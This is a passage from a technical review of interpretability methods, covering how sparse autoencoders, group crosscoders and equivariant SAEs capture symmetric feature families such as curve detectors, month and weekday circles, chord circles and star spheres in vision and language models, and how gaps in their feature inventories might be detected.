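The two pictures may therefore describe the same activity. Both are compatible with the finding that the ten neurons cover some angles poorly and the SAE covers them better, but they imply different ways to score an inventory. If the family is continuous, the right measure is how well the inventory represents curves at each angle, and the number of latents matters little.

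### Why the SAE's list may also be incomplete

The new latents corrected a list of neurons, but they are much weaker evidence about what the SAE itself missed. Gorton's later experiments showed that training on one branch had hidden some features.

Gorton had expected each feature to be confined to one branch of the layer, but an SAE trained on all the branches of mixed3b suggested that many are spread across several. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5 × 5 branch, and some had almost none there. An SAE trained only on that branch will therefore miss some features and capture only part of others. The curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the branch, so the restriction probably affected them less than most. Good coverage of curves is therefore weak evidence that the same SAE covered other features well.

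Covering one family densely can also make an SAE miss other features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points from a circle. With more latents, an SAE could divide the circle into shorter arcs, and its loss kept falling slightly until it had dozens of arcs. A large SAE might therefore use its latents to divide a common family ever more finely and leave out rare features.

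Their mathematical model gives the conditions for this. Suppose that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that covering a feature with n latents reduces the loss on it in proportion to n^−β. A large α means that features quickly become rare, and a small β means that extra latents for the same feature keep paying off. If β is smaller than α, the number of features D that receive at least one latent grows more slowly than the total number of latents N:

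D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only about 5.4 times as many features. In one of the researchers' simulations, a single common manifold used up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, and one of their experiments suggests they may not. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature occurred at different strengths, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. But real manifolds may be more complex than these shapes, and the researchers were unsure what would happen if a manifold rippled through many dimensions, as the higher harmonics suggest the curve manifold does.

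They also examined an SAE with 7,680 latents trained on mixed3b. A meaningful fraction of its latents pointed in almost the same direction as another latent. These may be fine divisions of a manifold, or they may be duplicates, which the sparsity penalty does little to prevent. Either way, an SAE can have many latents for curves without having found as many features.

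## Decomposition methods that build the symmetry in

An ordinary SAE does not indicate when two latents represent the same curve at different angles, so researchers have to sort its latents into families afterwards. Two newer methods use the transformations during training. A group crosscoder learns a separate direction for each feature under each transformation. An equivariant SAE learns one direction for each feature and a rule that generates the other members of its family. Both save manual sorting, but each assumes some of the family's structure, which limits what it can reveal about gaps.

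### Group crosscoders

A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that reconstructs several sets of activations from a single set of latents. Researchers introduced it to match features across layers or networks, and Gorton used it to match features across transformed copies of an image.

The network first processes every transformed copy of an image I. If a(gI) is the layer's activity for the copy gI, the crosscoder's target is one long list with a block for each transformation:

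x = [a(I), a(g₁I), a(g₂I), …]

The encoder receives only the first block, a(I), and computes the strengths of the latents as in an ordinary SAE. The decoder predicts all the blocks, so each latent's direction d also consists of blocks. For a latent that detects curves opening to the left, the first block is the direction that such a curve adds to the layer's activity, and the block for a quarter turn is the direction that the same curve adds after the image is rotated by that amount.

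Training minimises the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + z₃‖d₃‖ + …)

Here ‖d‖ is the length of a latent's direction across all its blocks. Using ‖d‖ replaces the ordinary SAE's requirement that every direction have length one.

The table gives an idealised example with four anticlockwise rotations. Each letter stands for one direction in the layer.

| Latent | No turn | 90° | 180° | 270° |
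|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve opening to the left | A | B | C | D |
| Curve opening downwards | B | C | D | A |
| Vertical line | P | Q | P | Q |
| Circle | R | R | R | R |

Moving the blocks of the first row one place to the left, with the first block going to the end, gives the second row. The two latents are therefore rotated copies, even if their directions look unrelated when compared block by block. Gorton's similarity score for latents i and j tries every transformation and keeps the best match:

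S(i, j) = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g dⱼ)

In this formula, g rearranges the blocks of dⱼ without changing the numbers inside them. A rotation shifts the blocks around a circle. A reflection swaps the blocks that correspond to rotated copies with those that correspond to mirrored copies. It also reverses their order, because an anticlockwise turn looks clockwise in a mirror.

Comparing the blocks within one row also shows a latent's own symmetry. The curve's blocks are all different, the line's repeat after half a turn, and the circle's never change. Researchers can therefore use the network's responses to determine how many members to expect, which avoids the false gaps that come from judging symmetry by the picture alone.

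Gorton trained a group crosscoder on mixed3b, the InceptionV1 layer that contains the curve detectors. The group's 32 transformations were 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees, and their reflections. Gorton sampled positions in each photograph as in the curve study, and followed the same point through all 32 transformed copies. The positions lay within a circle to avoid effects from the edges of the image.

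Gorton then plotted the latents with UMAP, an algorithm that places similar items close together. The latents formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had found by hand. One cluster contained divots and corners, arranged roughly from rounded to angular. A plot of an ordinary SAE's latents also had structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were less clear.

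In this comparison, the crosscoder's plot used the score maximised over transformations, while the SAE's plot used plain cosine similarity. Some of the clearer separation may come from the score rather than the crosscoder's features. Gorton also judged the clusters by eye.

The block comparison gave the expected result for the three latents Gorton showed, which ranged from strongly curved to straight. A curve detector's blocks matched again only after a full turn, while a line detector's also matched after half a turn. The loss does not specify this difference, so it reflects how the network responds to curves and lines.

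### A matrix for each transformation

Equivariant SAEs rest on a hypothesis about the network under study: transforming the input multiplies a layer's activity by a fixed matrix. If ψ(x) is the activity for image x, and g is a quarter turn, then for every image

ψ(gx) ≈ Mψ(x)

The four edge detectors in the earlier example satisfy this exactly, with a matrix M that moves each response one place along the list. Turning the image p times multiplies the activity by Mᵖ, so one matrix describes all the rotations.

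*Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) tested the hypothesis on two small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. One was convolutional and the other was an MLP, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Erdogan and Lucic fitted M to the 256 numbers in the middle layer, and it explained 98.7% of the variance in activity on rotated images. A baseline that assumed rotation changes nothing explained only 5% in the convolutional network and 49% in the MLP. Both networks had been trained on randomly rotated images, which probably made the result easier to obtain.

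Networks trained on photographs provide similar evidence. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, proposed fitting such maps to convolutional networks and found that flips and quarter turns change the activity approximately linearly. Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff (2026), in *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?*, compared a single matrix, applied at every position in a layer, with much more flexible predictors. For rotations and reflections, they first moved the activity to its new positions, so the matrix had to explain only the change at each point. In ConvNeXt and SwinV2, two image classifiers, the matrix often did nearly as well as the flexible predictors on held-out images. The results for DINOv3, a network trained without labels, were less consistent.

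Krey and colleagues also tested changes with no simple geometric rule, such as turning on a lamp or painting a car blue. The predicted change in activity pointed in roughly the right direction for transformations of the whole image, but much less reliably for local edits. A matrix is therefore likely to predict a rotated feature more reliably than, say, the version of a car detector that responds to police lights.

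A poor fit would not prove that the network lacks the family. Suppose a layer records the coordinates u and v of a point, and also their squares. After a turn of 45 degrees, the first coordinate becomes (u − v)/√2, and its square is

(u² − 2uv + v²)/2

No matrix can produce the term uv from u, v, u² and v², but the layer is exactly equivariant because u and v completely determine the rotated activity. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) constructs a case of this kind, in which the best fitted maps left errors of around 0.7. Shuffling the pairs of original and rotated images gave errors of 1.0 to 1.5, so the maps had captured part of the relationship, but someone judging by their errors would wrongly conclude that the layer was not equivariant.

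They propose checking whether pairs of images that are similar in the original activity remain similar after the transformation. On a scale from 0 to 1, this test gave 0.74 for their constructed case and 0.007 for a non-equivariant filter. The test doesn't require a matrix, but without one it cannot predict the direction of a missing feature.

A good overall fit doesn't rule out errors on rare features. The unexplained 1.3% of variance in Erdogan and Lucic's autoencoders is an average, and rare features contribute little to it. A matrix could fit common families almost perfectly and still predict the wrong siblings for a rare one.

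### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

An ordinary SAE tends to use a separate latent for every orientation of a feature, so large groups require many latents. Erdogan and Lucic instead make the latents invariant. The same latents should be active however the image is turned, and the matrix M then restores the orientation.

Each image needs a canonical copy, in an orientation that serves as the reference. The encoder E receives the activity for a copy turned p times, and the decoder D has to rebuild the activity for the canonical copy x. Training minimises the average of

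L_inv = ‖ψ(x) − D(E(ψ(gᵖx)))‖²

A separate loss trains the matrix:

L_M = ‖ψ(gᵖx) − Mᵖψ(x)‖²

The full reconstruction of the turned image's activity is then MᵖD(E(ψ(gᵖx))). M starts as the identity matrix, which is correct if rotation doesn't change the layer's activity. The encoder has two layers because a simpler one sometimes failed to become invariant, but the decoder is still an ordinary dictionary. A dictionary direction represents an invariant feature if it stays the same when multiplied by M, and an equivariant feature if it changes.

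The revised paper compares three losses for making the SAE invariant. The canonical loss, L_inv, trains the SAE to output the activity of the reference copy. The second trains it to produce the same latents for every copy of an image, and the third trains it to produce the same output. The revision also covers reflections, which need a second matrix because no sequence of rotations produces a reflection.

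An equivariant SAE has far fewer parameters than a group crosscoder with the same number of latents. For 2,048 latents and a layer of 256 numbers, its dictionary has about 524,000 parameters, and M adds about 66,000 regardless of the number of rotations. A crosscoder's decoder would need about 2.1 million parameters for four rotations, and 16.8 million for the 32 transformations in Gorton's experiment.

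Erdogan and Lucic first tested equivariant SAEs on artificial data with known features. With orbits of 8, 16 and 32 features, these SAEs recovered and detected the features better than the alternatives, including a group crosscoder, but reconstructed the data less well. In another test, with orbits of four and randomly chosen canonical features, the average cosine similarity between true features and their matched latents was 0.73–0.88.

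In that test, features were harder to detect from their single best latent when the dictionary was larger. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.61–0.68 with 8 latents and 0.29–0.45 with 32. With too many latents, the SAE probably spread one feature across several of them, a familiar problem that building in the symmetry does not prevent.

The main experiment used images with one of eight shapes in each quadrant. Six of the shapes have four orientations, and the other two have only two. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to answer 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a particular shape, or contains it in a particular orientation. For each question, the probe used a reconstruction built from only the most relevant latents.

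The table shows F1 scores for quarter turns with eight active latents per input, averaged over the two types of autoencoder and a vision transformer. The last column gives the best of the three invariance losses.

| Question | Latents available to the probe | Ordinary SAE | Wide ordinary SAE | Equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the shape present? | 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 1 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
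| Is the shape present? | 16 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 16 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

An equivariant SAE came first in 79 of the 80 comparisons that the researchers tabulated, and a wide ordinary SAE won the other. The advantage was largest for orientation, but part of it may come from the design of the test. The reconstruction includes Mᵖ, so someone has to supply the number of turns p. In these images p also determines the orientation of every shape, which an ordinary SAE must store in its latents. When the probes in the original experiments used only the latents, the equivariant SAE did best at recognising shapes but worse on questions that depended on rotation, as one would expect from invariant latents.

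**Galaxies and blood cells.** The revised paper also uses two larger networks, one trained on about a million galaxy images and the other on more than 380,000 images of single blood cells. The probes had to distinguish four types of galaxy and 18 types of cell. These labels do not depend on orientation, so these tasks can test whether the features are useful but not whether their rotated families are complete.

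The equivariant SAEs reconstructed activations less well than the alternatives for the galaxies, the cells and the vision transformer. They tended to do better on the two small shape autoencoders, although in the original experiments they had generally done worse there too. Probing results on the shapes improved even where reconstruction did not.

### Assuming a complete family and finding one

Suppose a network represents curves at 15 of 16 evenly spaced angles. An equivariant SAE that learns one curve direction d will still generate the 16 directions d, Md, M²d, …, M¹⁵d. The full set is built into the method, so the list would be the same if the network represented all 16 angles.

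The matrix could not leave out a single member, even if leaving it out would fit the data better. If M⁷d were zero, every later member would also be zero, including M¹⁶d, which has to equal d after a full turn. The only sign of the missing angle would be a larger error on images with a curve at that angle. Averaging over all images and angles would hide this increase, so a researcher would have to calculate the error separately for each feature and transformation.

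An older paper, *Group Invariant Dictionary Learning* (Soh, 2020), made the same assumption. It defined a dictionary as the orbits of a few directions, and found this most helpful when data were scarce or did not cover the full range of transformations. This is a sensible way to learn from limited data, but it adds directions that were absent from the data, so their presence in the dictionary is not evidence that a network represents them.

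A group crosscoder assumes less, since it learns each block separately and a block can be short. In the earlier ring of ten curve detectors, if the detectors' directions are at right angles to each other, a curve at one detector's preferred angle produces activity of length 1.04. Removing that detector reduces the length to 0.28, all of which comes from its neighbours. A crosscoder trained on the damaged network should therefore learn a noticeably short block for that angle. However, Gorton reports no block lengths, and the study's cosine similarities do not depend on length.

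The crosscoder's own list of latents can also have gaps, but the score S(i, j) is not designed to find them. It keeps the best transformation for each pair of latents, so three rotated curve detectors would all score highly with each other, as would a full set of 16. To count the members, one would choose a latent i and a transformation g, and look for the best partner:

max over j of cos(g dᵢ, dⱼ)

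A low value means that no latent represents that member. If the corresponding block has a normal length, the network probably represents the feature and the crosscoder has missed it. If the block is short, the network may not represent it at all. No published experiment seems to have used either measurement.

### Predicting siblings and searching an ordinary dictionary

To test whether a family is complete, one can use the symmetry to predict its members and then look for them in a dictionary trained without it. Such a dictionary may or may not contain the predicted directions, so a match is a real finding. The search would have four steps:

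1. Run the network on original and transformed images, fit a matrix A for each transformation, and check its predictions on new images.
2. Take the decoder direction d of a latent in an ordinary SAE and calculate the predicted sibling Ad.
3. Find the dictionary direction with the highest cosine similarity to Ad.
4. Repeat this for every transformation, and treat each prediction without a good match as a possible gap.

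Fitting a separate matrix for each transformation avoids the problem with powers of M, because one predicted sibling can be close to zero without affecting the others. A very short Ad would suggest the network barely responds to the transformed feature. In a convolutional layer, the researcher must also move the activity to its new position before fitting A, as Krey and colleagues did.

The calculation has to start from the decoder direction, because the encoder weights change differently. Yao and colleagues explain that when the activity is multiplied by A, a direction d becomes Ad, but the weights w that detect it must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same reading. (A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped.) The two rules agree only if A preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does. Any constant that the transformation adds to the activity can be ignored, because it cancels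 out of the difference that a feature makes.

Choosing the threshold for a match is harder. Cosine similarity can change when A stretches some directions more than others. For example, two directions 45 degrees apart, one of them horizontal, have a similarity of 0.71. If A triples all vertical distances, their similarity falls to 0.32. A fixed cut-off such as 0.7 could therefore produce false gaps. It would be better to set the threshold by comparing the similarities for siblings that researchers have already confirmed with those for random directions multiplied by the same matrix.

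The sibling may also be spread across several latents, as can happen with the circles and other curved shapes in Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*. So the search should also test whether a few latents combine to reproduce Ad. The number has to be small because enough latents from a large dictionary can usually reproduce any direction.

Nobody seems to have published this complete search. Erdogan and Lucic multiply dictionary directions by M, but they apply it to their own invariant SAE and do not search an ordinary SAE for the results. Bruintjes and colleagues use their partner score to look for transformed copies among a network's neurons, not among dictionary directions. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, measures how SAEs respond to pairs of changed inputs and does not generate sibling directions.

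Gorton describes the closest precedent in an appendix, without results. The method takes an ordinary SAE and records each latent's activity on every transformed copy of many images. Rearranging these records within each image has the same effect as transforming the feature, so one can check whether latent i on rotated images behaves like some latent j on the originals. This works even if no matrix describes the change in activity, but if the partner latent is missing, the method doesn't provide a direction to look for. It also requires comparing long records, which would contain 320,000 numbers per latent for 10,000 images and 32 transformations. Gorton preferred the group crosscoder because it does most of the heavy computation during training.

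## Feature families that text statistics predict in language models

For a language model, the nearest equivalent to rotating an image of a curve and running the network again is swapping words in the text. For example, each month name can be replaced with the next, with December becoming January, and doing this twelve times restores the original text. These shifts form a group, and the twelve months are a single orbit. Whether a language model represents the months as a family depends on what it learned from text, so recent predictions start from counts of how often words appear near each other.

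### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the names of weekdays and months in circles. They grouped the directions of an SAE by cosine similarity, rebuilt a layer's activity from one group at a time, and plotted the result along its principal components (the directions in which it varies most). In GPT-2, the weekdays lay in order around a circle in one group, and the months did in another. Mistral 7B had both circles too. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first reflected how strongly the whole group was active.

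The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems. The researchers next moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activity at that word to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activity. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, about as many as guessing would, so a network can represent a family without using it for the obvious task.

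It is less clear whether positions between two weekdays on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activity slightly towards Sunday, as if position on the circle varied continuously with time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found seven separate states. Clock times moved a weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activity halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. When a sentence could refer to either of two days, the activity mostly stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre.

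The weekday circle should therefore have seven features, and a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday is not a missing one. The result may not extend to continuously varying properties, such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues did not test.

### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from the text itself. They start with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Simple methods such as word2vec learn them only from which words appear near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear within a few words of each other. The normalised co-occurrence matrix has one entry for every pair of words:

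Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry in the matrix is 0 if the two words appear together as often as chance would suggest, 1 if they appear together three times as often as that, and never more than 2. Earlier work showed that word embeddings encode the matrix's leading eigenvectors, which are its strongest patterns. Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix rescales it but does not otherwise change it.

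The theory's main assumption is that the entry for two months depends only on the number of months between them, counted the shorter way round the year, so January and February have the same entry as November and December. The kernel, C(d), is the function that gives the entry for two months d apart. In Wikipedia, the entries for months follow this rule closely and fall off roughly exponentially with distance.

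This assumption alone makes the eigenvectors sines and cosines. Number the months from January = 0, and take a wave that repeats k times a year, with the value cos(30°·km) for month m. Multiplying the wave by the matrix gives, for month m,

Σ C(d) cos(30°·k(m + d)) = [Σ C(d) cos(30°·kd)] × cos(30°·km)

Both sums run over the twelve shifts d from −5 to 6. The two sides are equal because C(d) = C(−d), so the sine terms from equal steps forwards and backwards cancel. The bracket, which is the kernel's Fourier coefficient ĉₖ, is the same for every month, so the wave changes only in size. The sine wave with the same k has the same coefficient, and plotting the sine against the cosine produces a circle.

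Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shape in word embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and in the activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found independent evidence using small autoencoders trained on two other collections of text. The circles appeared in the trained weights and in the principal components of the data before any training.

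The exception was "May", which lay off the circle in the word embeddings because the word is usually a verb. It was also out of place in Gemma when the prompt contained only the month's name, but the distortion faded over the layers when the prompt began "The month of the year is". A search for a missing May feature should therefore use sentences in which the word clearly means the month, because other sentences may produce a false gap.

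The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level and recomputed the embeddings, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The time of year affects a large part of the co-occurrence matrix, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months has little effect on its main patterns. The family may therefore extend beyond the twelve month names, and a latent that points towards winter but matches no month could still belong to it.

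### A worked example with twelve months

Suppose the kernel is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of distance:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(d) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

Neighbouring months then appear together about 1.7 times as often as chance would suggest, and months half a year apart hardly more often than chance. The coefficient for the wave that repeats once a year is

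ĉ₁ = 1 + 2(0.5 × 0.87 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0 − 0.063 × 0.5 − 0.031 × 0.87) − 0.016 = 1.98

The factor of 2 is there because each distance occurs once forwards and once backwards. The other coefficients are calculated in the same way. For each k from 1 to 5, month m lies on a circle of radius √(ĉₖ/6), at an angle of 30° × k × m.

| Repeats per year (k) | Coefficient | Angle between neighbouring months | Radius | Share of variation |
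|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 30° | 0.58 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 60° | 0.41 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 90° | 0.32 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 120° | 0.27 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 150° | 0.24 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 180° | 0.17 | 4% |

The last row is a line, with the months alternating between its two ends. The five circles and the line together span eleven dimensions, the most that twelve points can span around their centre. On the second circle, months half a year apart, such as January and July, share a position. Adding one dimension of the second circle to the first bends the ring into a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringle crisp.

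Karkada and colleagues also give a formula for the radii when the kernel falls off exponentially. With many evenly spaced members, the radius of circle k is proportional to

1 / √(1 + π²σ²k²)

Here σ is the distance, in half-years, over which the kernel falls to about 37% of its value. A kernel that halves every month has σ = 0.24, so the second circle should be 0.69 times the size of the first. In the table, the ratio is 0.70. Raising C(0) adds the same amount to every coefficient, which enlarges all the circles but leaves their order unchanged.

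Suppose an inventory has no April feature. April is month 3, so it should lie at 90 degrees on the first circle and 180 degrees on the second. Its coordinates in the four dimensions of these two circles are (0, 0.58, −0.41, 0).

To turn these coordinates into a direction in a network, a researcher has to find where the circles lie in the layer's activity. One way is to fit both circles to the other eleven months and take the point at April's angles as the prediction for April. The table shows how well the predicted direction matches the true directions of April and its neighbours if the network follows the kernel exactly, with all directions measured from the fitted centre.

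| True direction | Cosine similarity in all dimensions | Cosine similarity within the two fitted circles |
|---|---|---|
| April | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| March or May | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Searching in all dimensions would match the prediction for April to March or May, even if the dictionary contained a perfect latent for April, because the fit builds its April from the other months and can't predict the third of the variation that lies outside the two circles. If April had no latent, the same search would still find March at 0.64 and might miss the gap. Comparing only within the planes of the fitted circles makes April the best match.

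### Chords, stars and other groups

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory from shifts round a circle to other groups. Their condition is that a transformation g may change the words but not their co-occurrence. If it turns word x into gx, then for every pair of words

M(gx, gy) = M(x, y)

The theory then predicts the family's shape from the group's irreducible representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each transformation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for performing both transformations in succession. For the months, one representation rotates a plane by 30 degrees for each month of the shift, and another rotates a plane by 60 degrees. Combining them gives a four-dimensional representation made of two planes that never mix. An irreducible representation can't be split into separate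 parts in this way.

Storan and colleagues proved that, under their condition, the coordinates of the word embeddings are entries of these matrices, multiplied by strengths that depend on the text. The group determines which shapes are available and the strengths set their sizes, so two collections of text with the same symmetry can produce the same circles with very different relative sizes.

**Months.** The researchers first repeated the month test on 17 million words of Wikipedia. Removing most uses of "may" as a verb raised the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions from 0.90 to 0.96. The coefficients were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. Perfect symmetry would make the two numbers in each pair equal, so the months are only approximately symmetric.

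**Chords.** The 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords) form a family with both rotations and reflections. Transposition moves every note by the same number of semitones, so it turns a major chord into another major chord. Inversion reflects the notes and turns major chords into minor ones. Transpositions alone would give two families of twelve, but inversions join them into one family of 24, much as reflection joins S-shapes and backwards S-shapes.

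Storan and colleagues tested this symmetry on the chord sequences of 371 chorales by Bach. The co-occurrence matrix for the 24 chords has 300 independent entries. Averaging the entries that should be equal under the full symmetry left 19 values, which explained 82% of the variation. Using transpositions alone left 26 values and explained 83%, so adding the reflections reduced the explained variation by only about one percentage point. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

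The theory predicts pairs of circles, with the major chords on one and the minor chords on the other. In the strongest pair, each semitone moves a chord 150 degrees around its circle. A fifth is seven semitones, so it moves a chord 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. This places chords a fifth apart next to each other, forming the circle of fifths that musicians use to organise keys. The same arrangement appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences.

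The researchers also used some of the chorales to predict the embeddings from others. Using the symmetry, they could make a good prediction from 12 chorales, but they needed about 50 to match it using raw counts, so symmetry can make up for missing data. However, every chord was present in the data, so the experiment did not test whether the theory can locate a missing chord.

**Stars and constellations.** An earlier study by Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich found that large language models arrange 188 stars, constellations and other sky objects roughly as they appear on the celestial sphere. The relevant group is the group of three-dimensional rotations, whose irreducible representations come in blocks of three, five, seven and more dimensions. The first block gives an ordinary sphere, and the later blocks, called spherical harmonics, describe finer patterns on it, as the higher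 waves do for the months.

Storan and colleagues looked for these blocks in the published activity of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the sphere came first, followed by the five-dimensional block and then signs of the seven-dimensional one. Five of the seven models had clear blocks in roughly this order. Mixtral 8x22B was borderline, and GPT-OSS-120B had little of the structure. The angle between two objects in the sky explained 58% of the variation in how similar the model's activity was for the two objects in the best model, 49% in Mistral Large 2 and 7% in GPT-OSS-120B. So a family that symmetry predicts can be strong in one language model and weak in another.

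The table gives the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions, and the average after randomly shuffling the names.

| Family and part of the prediction | Source | Similarity | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months, first two circles | Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Chords, strongest pair of circles | Bach chorales | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Chords, strongest pair of circles | ChordBERT | 0.91 | 0.29 |
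| Sky objects, sphere | Mistral Large 2 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Sky objects, five-dimensional block | Mistral Large 2 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Sky objects, sphere | Four astronomy books | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Sky objects, five-dimensional block | Four astronomy books | 0.39 | 0.27 |

These scores measure shape, because the researchers rotated each prediction to best fit the data before comparing the two. They did the same with the shuffled names, so the difference between the last two columns is more informative than the similarity alone.

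The evidence that text produces the sphere is weaker than the evidence for months and chords. The researchers did not have the language models' training text, so they tested for the symmetry in the models' activity. They chose the four books from 24 because objects close together in the sky tended to appear close together in their text, and choosing them this way makes a good fit more likely. The 17 million words of Wikipedia had no such tendency, partly because many star names have other meanings. In simulations, a collection with 32 to 64 times as much text as the four books matched the sphere about as well as Mistral Large 2. A large model's training text could easily include that much, but nobody has checked whether it does.

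### From a predicted shape to missing latents

The theory predicts how many dimensions a family needs, how its members are arranged in them and, if the co-occurrence counts are available, how large each part should be. Strictly, it applies only to word embeddings. It has also been observed to match activity in language models, but the proofs do not guarantee this because language models adapt a word's activity to its context.

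Text statistics do not predict one latent per member of a family. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer. The smallest, with 768 latents, had a single latent for all the days of the week. The largest, with 98,304, had ten, one for each day and three active on every day. The months split similarly.

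In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents in Mistral 7B that responded to month names. The twelve that contributed most accounted for only 28% of the latents' activity, so the latents did not simply correspond to the twelve months. They also trained a block decomposition, similar to the one Fel and colleagues used on curves, and one block contained the whole ring of months in order. As with curves, the number of units does not show whether a member of the family is missing.

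Comparing a circle with an SAE's latents is also difficult because a latent has one direction, while a circle occupies a plane. Yao and colleagues point out that these are different kinds of mathematical object, so a researcher has to define what counts as a match between them. They also note that an invertible linear change of coordinates preserves a feature's dimension but generally changes angles and lengths. Predicting that the months need at least two dimensions is therefore safer than predicting April's exact angle.

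A practical test could measure how well the SAE reproduces each month, whatever number of latents it uses. The first step would be to put all twelve months into the same sentences, record the activity at the month's name, and subtract each sentence's average over the months. This correction matters. When Gupta and colleagues did the same with weekdays in ordinary web text, the scatter within each weekday fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. The researcher would then fit the predicted circles and calculate an error for each month:

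Eₘ = ‖Q(xₘ − x̂ₘ)‖² / ‖Qxₘ‖²

Here xₘ is the average corrected activity for month m, x̂ₘ is the SAE's reconstruction after the same correction, and Q keeps only the part in the planes of the circles. The error is 0 if the SAE reproduces the month's position exactly and 1 if it places the month at the centre. A high error for April and low errors for the other months would indicate a gap in the dictionary, provided that the network places April near its predicted position. If the SAE has one latent that covers all the months equally and none that distinguish them, every error will be close to 1.

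No published study seems to have used the theory to count missing latents in this way. Engels and colleagues used an SAE to discover the circles. Karkada and colleagues, and Storan and colleagues, compared their predictions with embeddings and activity but not with SAE directions. The Alignment Forum post comes closest, since it checked a dictionary against the seven weekdays and found a latent for each. But it started from the weekday names and did not calculate where each latent's direction should lie. For calendar years, which form a series with ends, most latents covered ranges of years, and only the largest SAEs had more than a few latents for single years.

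## Sizes, dates and other graded series

Sizes, dates, temperatures and counts do not return to their starting point as angles, weekdays and months do. Changes of size still form a group, since shrinking undoes an enlargement and two enlargements in a row make a third. But the orbit of a circle under this group is infinite, and a network can represent only part of it, because a circle in an image cannot be smaller than a few pixels or larger than the image. The rule for orbits therefore gives no expected number of members, so researchers have to check whether an inventory covers the whole scale.

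### Circle detectors from small to large

Olah and colleagues found circle detectors of many sizes in InceptionV1, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers. Copies of a feature at different sizes are usually in different layers, unlike rotated copies, which often share one.

The network's design helps explain this. Each neuron receives input from a limited patch of the image, and the patches grow from layer to layer. If neighbouring positions in a layer's input are s pixels apart in the original image, a filter w positions wide adds (w − 1) × s pixels to the width of the patch. Steps that halve the resolution double s. This rule gives the following patch widths for InceptionV1.

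| Layer | Widest patch | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | 19 pixels | One tiny circle |
| mixed3a | 59 pixels | Small circles |
| mixed3b | 91 pixels | Medium circles and evolutes |
| mixed4a | 171 pixels | Large circles and evolutes |

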